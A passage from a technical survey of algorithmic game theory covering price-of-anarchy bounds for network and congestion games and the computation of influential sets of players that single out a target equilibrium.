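Ben-Zwi and Ronen therefore show that β can be an average, weighted by the players' payoffs in the worst equilibrium. In one of their examples, a central player is linked to one member of each of k cliques, which are groups whose members are all neighbours. The central player belongs to k + 1 sets, which gives a bound of 2(k + 1). Using the average lowers the bound to slightly above 2, and the true ratio is slightly below 2. On the four-player path, the average is 1.5 and the bound falls from 3.3 to 2.5.

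But these weights depend on the worst equilibrium, which we were trying to avoid computing. Another version uses only local information. If each player is an inner member of exactly one set, and the inner members earn at least a share ξ of their set's payoff in every local equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most a/ξ. For the path, the shares in the table are 3/5, 3/4 and 2/3, so ξ = 3/5 and the bound is 25/9, or about 2.8.

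All these versions leave open how to choose the sets. Larger sets have relatively less overlap, but the games on them take longer to solve. Ben-Zwi and Ronen note that existing algorithms for covering graphs with small sets do not apply directly, because a good choice depends on the payoffs as well as the graph. They also found no similar theorem for the price of stability.

### Smoothness

Roughgarden noticed that many proofs of bounds on the price of anarchy follow the same pattern. For payoffs, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every two joint actions x and x* satisfy

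Σ_i u_i(x*_i, x_−i) ≥ λ·W(x*) − μ·W(x).

The term for player i on the left is the payoff i would earn if it alone switched from its action in x to its action in x*. These payoffs do not all come from a single joint action, because each assumes that a different player has switched.

If x is a pure equilibrium and x* is the optimum, then

W(x) = Σ_i u_i(x) ≥ Σ_i u_i(x*_i, x_−i) ≥ λ·W(x*) − μ·W(x).

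The first inequality holds because no player gains by switching, and the second follows from smoothness. Rearranging gives W(x*)/W(x) ≤ (1 + μ)/λ. If players minimize costs, smoothness instead requires the sum on the left to be at most λ times the cost of x* plus μ times the cost of x, and the bound becomes λ/(1 − μ).

In one of Roughgarden's examples, firms choose where to open facilities. Opening another facility never lowers the total value to society, W, but it adds less when more are already open. Each firm earns at least the value its own facilities add, and together the firms earn at most W. Suppose each firm considers switching alone from its current locations in x to its locations in the optimum x*. Because of diminishing returns, the values that the firms' new facilities would add sum to at least what society would gain by opening all the optimal facilities on top of the current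 ones. That gain is at least W(x*) − W(x), so the game is (1, 1)-smooth and its price of anarchy is at most 2.

The same bound covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. In either kind, no player gains on average by committing in advance to a fixed action such as x*_i, so the first inequality above still holds on average. Smoothness holds for every joint action x, equilibrium or not, so the second inequality also holds on average. The bound also applies to the long-run average of repeated play if no player could have done noticeably better by using one action throughout.

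Because a smoothness proof also covers coarse correlated equilibria, it cannot give the exact ratio for pure equilibria when the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is worse than the worst pure one. Roughgarden gives the example of parallel links whose cost per user is a linear function of the number of users, plus a constant. Their pure price of anarchy is 4/3, but some mixed equilibria are worse. In other games, no λ and μ satisfy the smoothness inequality. For example, when players build a network together, combining one player's optimal links with everyone else's current links may leave the network disconnected, which has infinite cost.

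The smoothness bound can be loose even when the coarse correlated ratio is known. On the four-player path with zero-one payoffs, let x* be ++++. If x is −−−−, a player who switches alone to + matches nobody, so the left side of the smoothness inequality is 0 and μ must be at least λ. If x is +−+−, the left side is 3 and W(x) = 0, so 3 ≥ 6λ and λ is at most 1/2. The bound (1 + μ)/λ is therefore at least 3. The earlier coin-toss argument also covers coarse correlated equilibria, and it limits their ratio to 2 by comparing each player's payoff with that of a coin toss rather than an action from one particular optimum.

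In some games, such as opinion formation games, players choose from a continuous scale, so they can move slightly towards the optimum instead of all the way. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) uses a condition based on these small moves, called local smoothness, for opinion formation games on directed graphs. Local smoothness can give tighter bounds that still cover correlated equilibria.

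### Games with shared resources

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and incurs a cost for each that depends on how many players use it. We can treat it as a graphical game in which two players are neighbours if they could both use the same resource. The game is affine if each resource's cost per user is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users.

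To see where the bound for affine games comes from, take a resource whose cost per user equals its number of users. Suppose x players use it in the equilibrium and y in the optimum. If the y players switched to it one at a time, each would pay at most x + 1, for a total of at most y(x + 1). For all whole numbers x and y,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·x²,

and y² and x² are the resource's total costs in the optimum and the equilibrium. Roughgarden uses this inequality, which is due to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, to show that all affine congestion games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. Their price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

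*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) gives a game with three players and six resources that attains this bound. As before, each player's cost for using a resource is the number of players using it.

| Player | Choice in the equilibrium | Choice in the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 6 |

In the equilibrium, each player has a cost of 5. Player 1, for example, shares resources 4 and 5 and uses resource 6 alone. If it switched to resources 1 and 2, it would be the third user of one and the second user of the other, and its cost would still be 5. The total cost is 15, compared with 6 in the optimum, where no players share a resource.

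Roughgarden proved that smoothness gives the exact worst-case ratio for congestion games, whatever cost functions we allow. The result relies on the system's cost being the sum of the players' costs. A designer who adds tolls, or who programs machines to respond to artificial costs, may care about a total other than this sum.

For example, suppose the designer of an affine congestion game doubles every player's cost but still uses the original costs to measure the system's cost. The equilibria and the true price of anarchy stay the same, but the best bound from ordinary smoothness rises from 2.5 to about 7.3. This happens because the proof still relies on the system's cost being at most the sum of the players' costs, although it is now half that sum.

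Chandan and colleagues avoid this loss with generalised smoothness. Let J_i be player i's cost and C the system's cost. They require

Σ_i J_i(x*_i, x_−i) − Σ_i J_i(x) + C(x) ≤ λ·C(x*) + μ·C(x).

In an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so C(x) is at most the right-hand side. This again gives a ratio of at most λ/(1 − μ), but now the system's cost need not be related to the sum of the players' costs. When these two costs are equal, the condition is ordinary smoothness.

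### A linear program for the worst case

For games with shared resources, Chandan and colleagues compute the exact worst-case ratio with a small linear program. Each resource with x users costs the system c(x) and costs each user f(x), both multiplied by a weight that may differ between resources. For a given number of players n, the program is:

maximise ρ

subject to c(y) − ρ·c(x) + ν·[(x − z)·f(x) − (y − z)·f(x + 1)] ≥ 0, with ν ≥ 0.

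Here x is the number of players who use the resource in the equilibrium, y the number who use it in the optimum, and z the number who use it in both. Each type of resource has one constraint for each relevant combination of x, y and z, so the number of constraints grows only as n².

The bracket compares the x − z players who would leave the resource with the y − z players who would join it. Summed over all resources, it equals the players' total cost in the equilibrium minus the total of the costs each would have after switching alone to their choice in the optimum. This difference is at most 0 because no player gains by switching alone. Multiplying the constraints by the resources' weights and adding them up therefore gives C(x*) ≥ ρ·C(x), so the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ. For affine costs, the solution is ρ = 2/5 and ν = 3/5, which gives the bound of 5/2 again.

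Chandan and colleagues also prove that for each n some game with at most 2n resources attains the bound 1/ρ. Its resources form one or two rings, and each player uses a run of consecutive resources. With 25 players, the program gives these values for congestion games:

| Cost per user, with x users | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| constants and multiples of x | 2.5 |
| the same, plus multiples of x² | 9.58 |
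| the same, plus multiples of x² and x³ | 41.5 |
| multiples of √x | 1.50 |
| multiples of log(x) + 1 | 1.835 |

Researchers had found the first three by hand, each with its own inequality, while the last two were new.

A second linear program chooses the players' costs f to make the worst-case ratio as low as possible. A designer could use it to set tolls. If there are several types of resource, the program can choose the best f for each type separately, and the price of anarchy of the whole class is then the highest of the values for the individual types. With an arbitrary f, however, mixing types can make the ratio worse than it is for any single type.

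### One game on every link

The bounds for matching games come from the fact that a player can always copy its neighbours. In *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks*, Davis, Goldman and colleagues (2011) study players who each choose one of k actions and play the same two-player game with every neighbour. If both players on a link choose action i, each earns v_i > 0 from that link, and otherwise neither earns anything from it. The largest value is v_k. For example, friends choosing between communication technologies benefit from having the same one.

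On every graph, the pure price of anarchy of such a game is at most

v_k · (1/v_1 + 1/v_2 + … + 1/v_k).

To see why, take a player with d neighbours, of whom d_i choose action i. In an equilibrium, its payoff p is at least v_i·d_i for every i, so p/v_i ≥ d_i. Summing over i gives p·(1/v_1 + … + 1/v_k) ≥ d. In the optimum, everyone chooses action k and the player earns v_k·d, which is at most p times the bound. The same calculation works for average payoffs, so the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

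With two actions worth 1 and 2, the bound is 2·(1 + 1/2) = 3. It is attained by two groups of three players in which each player is linked to the three players in the other group. In one equilibrium, two players in each group choose the action worth 1 and the third chooses the action worth 2. Every player then earns 2 and would still earn 2 after switching actions. In the optimum, everyone earns 6.

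With only two players, the worst pure equilibrium has both choosing the action worth 1, and the ratio is 2. More generally, Davis and colleagues show that the highest ratio on any network is at least the two-player ratio plus k − 1 and at most k times the two-player ratio. The extra loss occurs because players in a large network can split among the actions in proportions that leave everyone indifferent. These proportions equal the action probabilities in a mixed equilibrium of the two-player game, where each action's probability is proportional to 1/v_i.

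### When players cannot copy each other

The argument fails if the players have different actions available. Apt and colleagues study games in which each player chooses a colour from its own list and earns 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. Suppose each player can choose either a private colour, which nobody else has, or a colour common to all. If everyone chooses their private colour, nobody earns anything, and no player can gain by switching alone. This is an equilibrium with zero welfare, so the price of anarchy is infinite on every graph with at least one link.

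Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, consider a larger class of games. Both players on a link receive the same non-negative payoff, which can depend in any way on their two actions. They show that the ratio remains unbounded whatever rule is used to divide this payoff between the players.

In the bad equilibrium above, any two neighbours could gain by switching together. A k-equilibrium is a joint action from which no group of up to k players can all gain by switching together. Rahn and Schäfer prove that, for n players and k ≥ 2, the price of anarchy for k-equilibria is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1).

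Their proof starts with a k-equilibrium x, an optimum x* and any group of k players. If the whole group switched to x*, at least one member would not gain. That member therefore earns at least as much in x as it would after the switch, which is at least what it earns in x* from its links within the group. We remove this player and repeat the argument with the remaining members. We count each link within the group once, when we remove the first of its two players, so the group's total payoff in x is at least the sum of the payoffs on these links in x*.

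Adding these inequalities over all groups of size k gives the bound. Each player belongs to a share k/n of all groups, while each link lies inside a share k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of them. The optimal welfare counts every link twice, once for each player. So

(k/n)·W(x) ≥ [k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1))]·W(x*)/2,

and W(x*)/W(x) ≤ 2(n − 1)/(k − 1). With 101 players, the bound is 200 for pairs, 20 for groups of up to 11, and 2 if all the players can switch together.

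The bound is almost tight, as shown by a game with a core of k players who are all neighbours and n − k outsiders who are each linked to every core player but not to each other. Core players can choose red or green, and outsiders can choose blue or green. If the core chooses red and the outsiders choose blue, each core player earns k − 1 and the outsiders earn nothing. For a group to gain, its members would have to switch to green and include a core player, because outsiders can only match core players. But that core player would match at most k − 1 others, so would not gain. If everyone chose green, welfare would be 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) − 1 times as high.

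The bound applies only if a k-equilibrium exists. Apt and colleagues show that in the colour games with equal payoffs on all links, a 2-equilibrium always exists but a 3-equilibrium may not. With unequal link payoffs, even a 2-equilibrium may not exist, and Rahn and Schäfer prove that deciding whether a k-equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 2. On trees, these colour games always have a strong equilibrium (k = n), for which the ratio is at most 2. If groups switch only when every member more than doubles its payoff, stable outcomes exist in all of Rahn and Schäfer's games, but the bound also doubles.

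Kleer and Schäfer (2023) bound the price of anarchy in clustering games, where players may want to match some neighbours and differ from others. The bounds depend on the graph's maximum degree or on the density of its densest subgraph.

### Colouring games and reluctant players

In a colouring game, each player chooses one of k colours and earns the total weight of its links to neighbours with other colours. Bilò, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Performance of Mildly Greedy Players in k-Coloring Games* that if players switch colours only when this multiplies their payoff by more than 1 + ε, the worst-case price of anarchy is exactly k/(k − 1) + ε.

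An averaging argument explains this number. Let D be the total weight of a player's links and p its payoff, so that links to neighbours with its own colour have weight D − p. If the player tried each of the other k − 1 colours in turn, it would earn (k − 1)·D − p in total, because each neighbour with a different colour would match it exactly once. None of these payoffs can exceed (1 + ε)·p, so

(k − 1)·(1 + ε)·p ≥ (k − 1)·D − p.

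Rearranging gives D/p ≤ k/(k − 1) + ε. No player can earn more than D in the optimum, so the same limit applies to welfare.

Bilò and colleagues obtain the bound from a linear program instead. They fix the equilibrium and the optimum, and the program finds the link weights that make the equilibrium as bad as possible. Any feasible solution of the dual program bounds how bad the equilibrium can be, and the one they use gives equal weight to all of a player's alternative colours.

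A game with k² players shows that the bound is tight for ε = 0. The players form k teams of k, and every two players from different teams are linked. If each team has its own colour, every link joins two different colours. If each team uses every colour once, a player has k − 1 neighbours of each colour, so it does not gain by switching and earns (k − 1)/k of its maximum. The ratio is 2 with two colours, where the game is the four-player cycle from Lampis's work, and 10/9 with ten colours. For larger ε, Bilò and colleagues use the same graph with unequal link weights.

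Reluctance to switch makes the worst stable outcome worse, but it can improve the outcome after one round. Bilò and colleagues also study a single round in which each player gets one turn to switch to its best colour. With two colours and ε = 0, welfare after the round can be arbitrarily far below the optimum, but if players switch only when this more than doubles their payoff, the optimum is at most three times the welfare after the round. With k ≥ 5 colours, the ratio of the optimum to the welfare after the round is at most the larger of k/(k − 2) and k/(k − 1) + ε, whatever the starting colours.

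### Inoculation games

In an inoculation game, each of n players can pay C for protection against a virus. The virus then starts at a random player and spreads along links between unprotected players, and everyone it infects loses L. An unprotected player in a connected cluster of m unprotected players becomes infected with probability m/n, so its expected cost is mL/n. Because this cost depends on the whole cluster and not only on the player's neighbours, the game is not strictly a graphical game.

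If no player has more than Δ neighbours, the worst-case price of anarchy is of order √(nΔ). This ratio depends on how many clusters a few protected players can create. For the upper bound, suppose the graph is connected and nΔ ≥ 4. In an equilibrium, no player pays more than C, because any player could buy protection, and no player pays more than L, because any player could go without it. The total cost is therefore at most n·min(C, L) ≤ n√(CL).

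Now suppose that the optimum protects s players. If s = 0, the optimum costs nL and no equilibrium is worse. If s is more than n/2, the optimum costs more than nC/2 and the ratio is below 2. Otherwise, at least n/2 players are unprotected. Each of their clusters has a link to a protected player, so there are at most sΔ clusters. A cluster of m players costs m²L/n in total, and the sum is lowest when all clusters have the same size. The optimum therefore costs at least

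s·C + nL/(4sΔ) ≥ √(nCL/Δ),

because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Dividing n·√(CL) by this gives √(nΔ). In a disconnected graph, the same argument applies to each connected piece.

A tree of 220 players shows how such a large loss can occur. Ten of the players are hubs with three links each, and the rest form 21 chains of ten players. Nine chains connect the hubs in a row, and the others hang from the hubs. Suppose protection costs as much as an infection, so C = L. If nobody buys protection, everyone becomes infected and loses L. Nobody would gain by buying protection, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 220L. Protecting only the hubs costs 10L and limits the expected losses of the other players to about 9.5L. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 11, compared with an upper bound of about 26. In larger trees of this kind,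 with Δ links per hub and as many players in each chain as there are hubs, the ratio is about half of √(nΔ).

### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs | How tight it is |
|---|---|---|
| Local prices of anarchy | equilibria of small groups for all surroundings | almost exact for some games, but loose when groups overlap a lot |
| Smoothness | an inequality that holds for all joint actions | exact worst case for congestion games, but 3 instead of 1.5 on the four-player path |
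| Linear program for shared resources | cost functions and the number of players | exact worst case for each number of players |
| Comparing each player's alternatives | payoffs on the links | exact worst case for one coordination game on every link and for colouring games |
| Switches by groups | numbers of players in the game and in a group | within 1 of the worst case |

Local prices of anarchy suit a particular game with irregular payoffs, because they use its actual payoff tables. The small games also take far less computation than the whole game. If a set has 10 members and 6 outside neighbours, with two actions each, there are only 2^16 = 65,536 combinations to check, however large the rest of the graph is. The class-wide bounds require less information but don't account for most of the differences between graphs.

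Finding the best guarantee from smoothness is NP-hard for a single game with a compact description. The linear program avoids this problem because it finds the worst game in a class, where only the numbers of users matter, rather than the ratio of one given game.

The earlier construction with the action "out" also limits all these methods. Unless P = NP, any valid upper bound on the price of anarchy that we can compute in polynomial time for every graphical game must be enormous for some games whose equilibria have no efficiency loss.

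## Sets of players that leave only one equilibrium

A bound on the price of anarchy limits how much the players can lose in the worst pure equilibrium. They lose less if somebody can steer them to a better one, and a natural way to do this is to persuade a few players whose actions determine everyone else's. An influential set formalises this idea. It is a set of players whose joint actions in the target equilibrium occur in no other pure equilibrium. Finding the smallest such set is a classic covering problem. Persuading its members may not be enough, however, because the other players do not always move to the target equilibrium when the members are held to their actions.

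### A goal and a preference over sets

Irfan and Ortiz (2011), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Influence in Networks*, build the definition from a game and two functions. The goal function g(x, S) scores each pure equilibrium x, and the equilibrium x* with the highest score becomes the target. The preference function r(S) ranks sets of players. Write x_S for the actions of the players in S. A most influential set has the highest r(S) among all sets S for which

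{x : x is a pure equilibrium and x_S = x*_S}

contains only x*.

The simplest goal function is 1 for one chosen equilibrium and 0 for all others. Another counts the players who choose +1, which suits a campaign to get as many people as possible to adopt some behaviour. The goal function can also be welfare, which makes the target the equilibrium that determines the price of stability. It can also depend on S, so different sets can have different targets. In one of Irfan and Ortiz's examples, it is a weighted sum of the actions inside S minus a weighted sum of those outside it. The preference function usually favours smaller sets, but it can also weight the players, for example by how easy they are to reach.

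When players on a path want to match their neighbours, "everyone +1" and "everyone −1" tie for the highest welfare. The formal definition collects every equilibrium that agrees on S with any of the top-scoring ones. Each of the two agrees with itself, so the collection includes both whatever S is. Irfan and Ortiz's description in words only requires the set to single out some desired equilibrium, so the sensible reading is to pick one of the tied equilibria as the target. From here on, the target is fixed and smaller sets are better.

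The set of all players is always influential, and an influential set stays influential if more players join it. If the game has only one pure equilibrium, even the empty set is influential.

### From equilibria to hitting sets

Irfan and Ortiz represent the equilibria as a hypergraph, a graph whose links, called hyperedges, can each join any number of nodes. Each node pairs a player with an action, so n players with two actions each give 2n nodes. Each pure equilibrium is a hyperedge with n nodes, one per player. On the four-player path, for example, ++−− is the hyperedge {(1, +), (2, +), (3, −), (4, −)}. The task is to find the smallest set of nodes in the target's hyperedge that no other hyperedge fully contains.

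Finding the smallest influential set of players is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a given collection. For each equilibrium x other than the target, let D(x) be the set of players who act differently in x and in the target. The target actions of the players in a set S are compatible with x exactly when none of those players is in D(x). So S is influential exactly when it includes a member of every D(x).

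For the four-player path and the target ++++, the sets are:

| Other equilibrium | D(x) |
|---|---|
| ++−− | 3, 4 |
| −−++ | 1, 2 |
| −−−− | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

One player from each end pair is enough, which gives four smallest sets: {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

Any hitting set problem can also be turned into a problem of finding influential players. Each element becomes a player, and the target is "everyone +1". Each set in the collection becomes a joint action in which its members play −1 and everyone else plays +1. The sets D(x) are then exactly the sets in the collection, so an algorithm that finds smallest influential sets from a list of equilibria also solves the hitting set problem.

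Irfan and Ortiz's proof is about hypergraphs, but any list of joint actions is exactly the set of pure equilibria of some game. In one such game, every player's payoff is minus the number of players who would have to switch to reach the nearest joint action on the list. At a listed joint action everyone earns 0, the maximum, so nobody gains by switching. At any other joint action, at least one player can gain by switching to get one step closer to the list. However, all players may be neighbours of each other in this game, so the construction does not show that the problem is hard on sparse graphs.

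### Choosing players one at a time

A greedy algorithm often finds a small influential set. At each step, it adds the player whose target action, combined with the choices so far, leaves the fewest equilibria. It stops when only the target equilibrium remains. If the game has h pure equilibria, the resulting set is at most 1 + ln h times as large as the smallest influential set.

To see why, suppose that the smallest influential set has k players and that r unwanted equilibria remain at some step. Together, those k players rule out all r of them, so at least one of the k rules out at least r/k. The greedy choice does at least as well and leaves at most r(1 − 1/k). After t steps, the number of unwanted equilibria is at most

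(h − 1)(1 − 1/k)^t ≤ (h − 1)e^(−t/k).

Once t reaches k·log h, this is below 1, so no unwanted equilibrium remains. Rounding up to a whole number of steps adds at most one player, so the set has at most k·log h + 1 players, which is at most k(1 + log h).

The greedy algorithm can miss the smallest set. Suppose that four players have the target ++++ and six other equilibria, in which the players at −1 are {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {2}, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. Players 1 and 2 are enough, since each rules out a different three. But player 3 rules out four, so the algorithm picks it first and then still needs both 1 and 2.

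In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than the greedy one unless P = NP. Irfan and Ortiz point out that, under the same assumption, a guarantee within c·log h is impossible for some constant c > 0. Later work settles the constant for set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here the items are the h − 1 unwanted equilibria, and each player covers those in which it departs from the target. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces the limits back to Lund and Yannakakis, who in 1994 excluded only factors below a quarter of the logarithm and needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proves that a factor of (1 − ε)·log n is NP-hard for n items and every ε > 0.

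Both the guarantee and the hardness result assume that the list of equilibria is given. The greedy algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of this list, which can be exponentially longer than the description of the game. The hardness result means that choosing the players is difficult even with the list. The greedy algorithm does not need the list if it can count the equilibria compatible with a partial choice of actions, but that count can be very hard to compute.

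The guarantee is also weak when there are many equilibria. The 20-player path has 8,362, so the factor is about 10. Choosing all 20 players gives a set only twice as large as the optimum, because the smallest influential set for "everyone +1" has 10 players.

### Six players on a path

A path of six players who want to match their neighbours has 10 pure equilibria. The target is again "everyone +1".

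| Player added | Equilibria left | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | all |
| 1 | 5 | ++++++, ++++−−, +++−−−, ++−−−−, ++−−++ |
| 4 | 2 | ++++++, ++++−− |
| 6 | 1 | ++++++ |

Any player could have come first, because reversing everyone's action turns each equilibrium into another, and so every player plays +1 in exactly half of them. After player 1, adding player 2 would rule out no more equilibria, because an end player always matches its neighbour. Adding player 3 would leave three equilibria, and adding player 4, 5 or 6 would leave two. Once player 4 is in the set, adding either 5 or 6 leaves only one.

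Three players is the minimum, because this target requires at least half the players on any path of even length.

The set needed also depends on the target. If the target is +++−−−, players 3 and 4 are enough. Both are necessary, because the equilibrium ++−−−− differs from the target only in player 3's action, and ++++−− only in player 4's. Players 3 and 4 are on either side of the boundary between the two blocks, so their actions determine where it lies. The target "everyone +1" has no boundary, and the set has to exclude a separate block of −1s in each of three places.

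On a path of n ≥ 4 players, a set is influential for "everyone +1" exactly when it includes at least one player from every link, except possibly the link between players 2 and 3 and the link between players n − 2 and n − 1. If two neighbours switch to −1 together, the result is an equilibrium unless it leaves an end player at +1 with its only neighbour at −1, which happens only on those two links. The set must therefore include a player from every other link. This is also enough, because every longer block of −1s that occurs in an equilibrium includes one of those other links.

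### Holding players to their actions

In their first paper, Irfan and Ortiz write that the behaviour of a most influential set "forces every other individual to a unique choice of behavior". The four-player path shows that this need not be true. Players 1 and 4 form an influential set for ++++. If they are held at +1 while players 2 and 3 both choose −1, players 2 and 3 each have one neighbour at +1 and one at −1. Both are therefore indifferent and can stay at −1 indefinitely.

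The only reason the joint action +−−+ is not an equilibrium is that players 1 and 4 would rather switch to −1. Holding them both at +1 removes that reason.

The commitment test is a stricter requirement that takes this into account. A set of players passes if fixing them at their target actions, whether or not these are best responses, leaves the remaining players with only one equilibrium among themselves. Every set that passes is influential, because if another equilibrium of the full game agreed with the target on the set, the remaining players' actions in it would be a second equilibrium among themselves. The converse is false, since the pair {1, 4} is influential but does not pass.

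On a path with the target "everyone +1", a set passes the commitment test exactly when it includes at least one player from every link. If it does, every free player has all its neighbours held at +1, so it strictly prefers +1. If neither player on a link is in the set, both can choose −1, because each then matches at least half of its neighbours. Any free end player next to one of them also chooses −1.

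The two tests therefore differ only on the two exempt links. With four players, all four of the smallest influential sets pass except {1, 4}. With six players, only four of the eight smallest sets pass: {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. The greedy algorithm chooses {1, 4, 6}, which fails because players 2 and 3 can settle on −1.

On these paths, the tests agree on how many players are necessary, but they can differ widely on a graph where all players are neighbours. Suppose 101 such players each want to match as many others as possible. In a pure equilibrium they must all play the same action, because a player stays at +1 only if a majority of the 101 play +1, and the same holds for −1. Fixing any single player's action therefore leaves only one pure equilibrium, so any single player is an influential set. But if somebody holds one player at +1 while the rest play −1, each of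 the other 100 sees 99 players at −1 and one at +1, and strictly prefers to stay. Passing the commitment test takes 51 players, and ties account for almost none of this gap.

Irfan and Ortiz insist that the chosen players be content too, because they want the final outcome to be stable for everybody. They criticise diffusion models, in which a behaviour spreads from a few initial adopters, because those adopters may end up preferring to switch back. When they tried such a method on a model of the US Senate, 536 of the 1,189 groups of four senators that brought about the desired majority included someone who would rather have voted the other way. This is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another, but it does not show that the other players will reach the preferred one. Someone who pays people to adopt a product, or fixes the settings of a few machines, can hold those players to their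 actions even if they would prefer to switch, and needs to know what the other players will do.

The commitment test is easy to carry out when +1 never becomes less attractive to a player as more of the others choose it. The test holds the chosen players at +1, starts everyone else at −1, and lets players switch one at a time when they strictly prefer +1. Nobody wants to switch back, so the process ends after at most one switch per player. It ends at the equilibrium with the fewest players at +1, and the set passes exactly when that equilibrium has everyone at +1. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (2025) uses the same starting point and also keeps indifferent players at −1, in a model where people's actions and opinions affect each other. *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions* (2026) then looks for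 the fewest people to target so that everyone ends up at +1.

### Very small changes in payoffs

The six-player path has so many equilibria because a player whose two neighbours disagree is indifferent between +1 and −1. Suppose that each player earns an extra 0.01 for playing +1. A player whose neighbours disagree must then play +1, so no −1 can be next to a +1 in equilibrium. Only "everyone +1" and "everyone −1" remain, and any single player's action is enough to distinguish them. One player is also enough for the commitment test. If that player is fixed at +1, its neighbours prefer +1, then so do their neighbours, and so on to both ends.

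An extra 0.01 for playing −1 also leaves only the same two equilibria, because a player whose neighbours disagree with each other must now play −1. A single player is again an influential set. But if somebody holds that player at +1 while everyone else is at −1, no other player switches. A set now passes the commitment test only if it includes at least one end of every link, which takes three players.

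| Extra payoff of 0.01 | Pure equilibria | Smallest influential set | Smallest set that passes the commitment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| for +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| for −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Making the target slightly less attractive thus reduces the smallest influential set from three players to one, even though the others are no easier to persuade. The price of anarchy is just as sensitive to this small change. With zero-one payoffs, either bonus lowers it from 1.67 to about 1.01.

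In the most extreme game, no player affects any other and every player is always indifferent. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2012) uses it as an example in which all 2^n joint actions are equilibria. Its only influential set is the set of all n players. If every player gets even a tiny bonus for playing +1, "everyone +1" becomes the only equilibrium, and the empty set is then influential.

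In *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*, Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020) let indifferent players move to the target action, which makes the target easier to reach. They hold some players at the target and ask whether all the others can reach it through a series of switches that never lower the switching player's payoff. Holding one player is enough on any connected graph where nobody has more than two neighbours. When every player neighbours every other, half of them, rounded down, must be held, so 50 of the 101 players above must still be held.

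On a 10 × 10 grid, the 10 players on a diagonal are enough, because each player in the diagonal rows next to them has at least half their neighbours at +1, and the same then holds for each following row out to the corners. If ties do not favour +1, even an influential set needs at least 25 players, because the grid divides into 25 blocks of 2 × 2 players and each block must contain a chosen player. Otherwise, all four players in a block could switch to −1 together without giving anyone a reason to move.

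Indifferent players might also choose at random. Suppose that at each update, one free player moves to a best response, tossing a coin if it is indifferent. Como and colleagues show that if every player strictly prefers its own action in the target equilibrium, these updates reach the target with probability 1 exactly when a suitable series of switches exists. On the four-player path, with players 1 and 4 held at +1 and the middle pair starting at −1, reaching the target takes five updates on average. With only player 1 held and the rest starting at −1, it takes an average of 27. The pair {1, 4} fails the commitment test, but the bad outcome persists only if indifferent players keep their current actions.

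Even in this favourable case, finding the smallest set is NP-complete for players who want to match the majority of their neighbours. Como and colleagues' proof turns a 3SAT formula into a graph, so the difficulty does not depend on any list of equilibria. Each variable becomes two linked players, "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a player linked to the players for its three literals and to a common hub. Each literal's player also has one leaf for every clause that contains the literal, and the hub has one more leaf than there are clauses.

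If an assignment satisfies the formula, holding the hub and the literals that the assignment makes true is enough. Each clause player has four neighbours, at least two of whom are held at +1, so it can switch. The remaining literal players then have a majority of neighbours at +1 and can switch, and the leaves switch too. Conversely, the leaves prevent the hub and each variable's pair from moving first, so each of these groups needs a held player. When each group has only one held player, all the clause players can switch only if the held literals satisfy the formula.

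### Different games with the same equilibria

Whether a set of players is influential depends on who affects whom only through the list of equilibria. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* gives three linear influence games in which this matters. Each has three players, thresholds of zero, and only two pure equilibria, "everyone +1" and "everyone −1". In the first two games, player 1 is always indifferent.

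| Who follows whom | Single players that are influential | Single players that pass the commitment test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 follows 1, and 3 follows 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 both follow 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| each follows the majority of the other two | 1, 2 and 3 | none |

In the first game, player 3 affects nobody, but its action still identifies the equilibrium because player 3 copies player 2, who copies player 1. If player 3 were held at +1, the other two could still both play −1. An influential set is thus one whose actions let us infer everyone else's if the outcome is an equilibrium. This is what an observer needs to predict a vote from a few early declarations, but a campaigner who wants to change the vote needs a set that passes the commitment test, or at least one that works with the way people actually resolve ties.

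On the other hand, influential sets are much easier to learn from data. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* reconstructs games from records of joint actions, without any information about payoffs. Such records cannot distinguish between the three games, but this does not matter for finding influential sets, which are the same in all three. It does matter for the commitment test, whose results differ between the games. When several games explain the data equally well, the method favours sparse graphs, so it would generally select either of the first two games over the third. If the third were the true one, an analyst would wrongly conclude that holding player 1 is enough, when it takes two players. Checking the direct influences between players would require controlled experiments.

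## The cost of testing a set and counting equilibria

The greedy algorithm chooses each player by counting, for every candidate, the pure equilibria that agree with the target on that candidate and on everyone already chosen. With n players, this takes at most n(n + 1)/2 counts. Checking whether a finished set is influential takes less information, because it only matters whether the count is exactly 1 or more than 1.

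Irfan and Ortiz work out how hard these tasks are in linear influence games, where a few numbers replace each player's payoff table.

### Weights and thresholds

Each player i in a linear influence game plays +1 or −1 and earns

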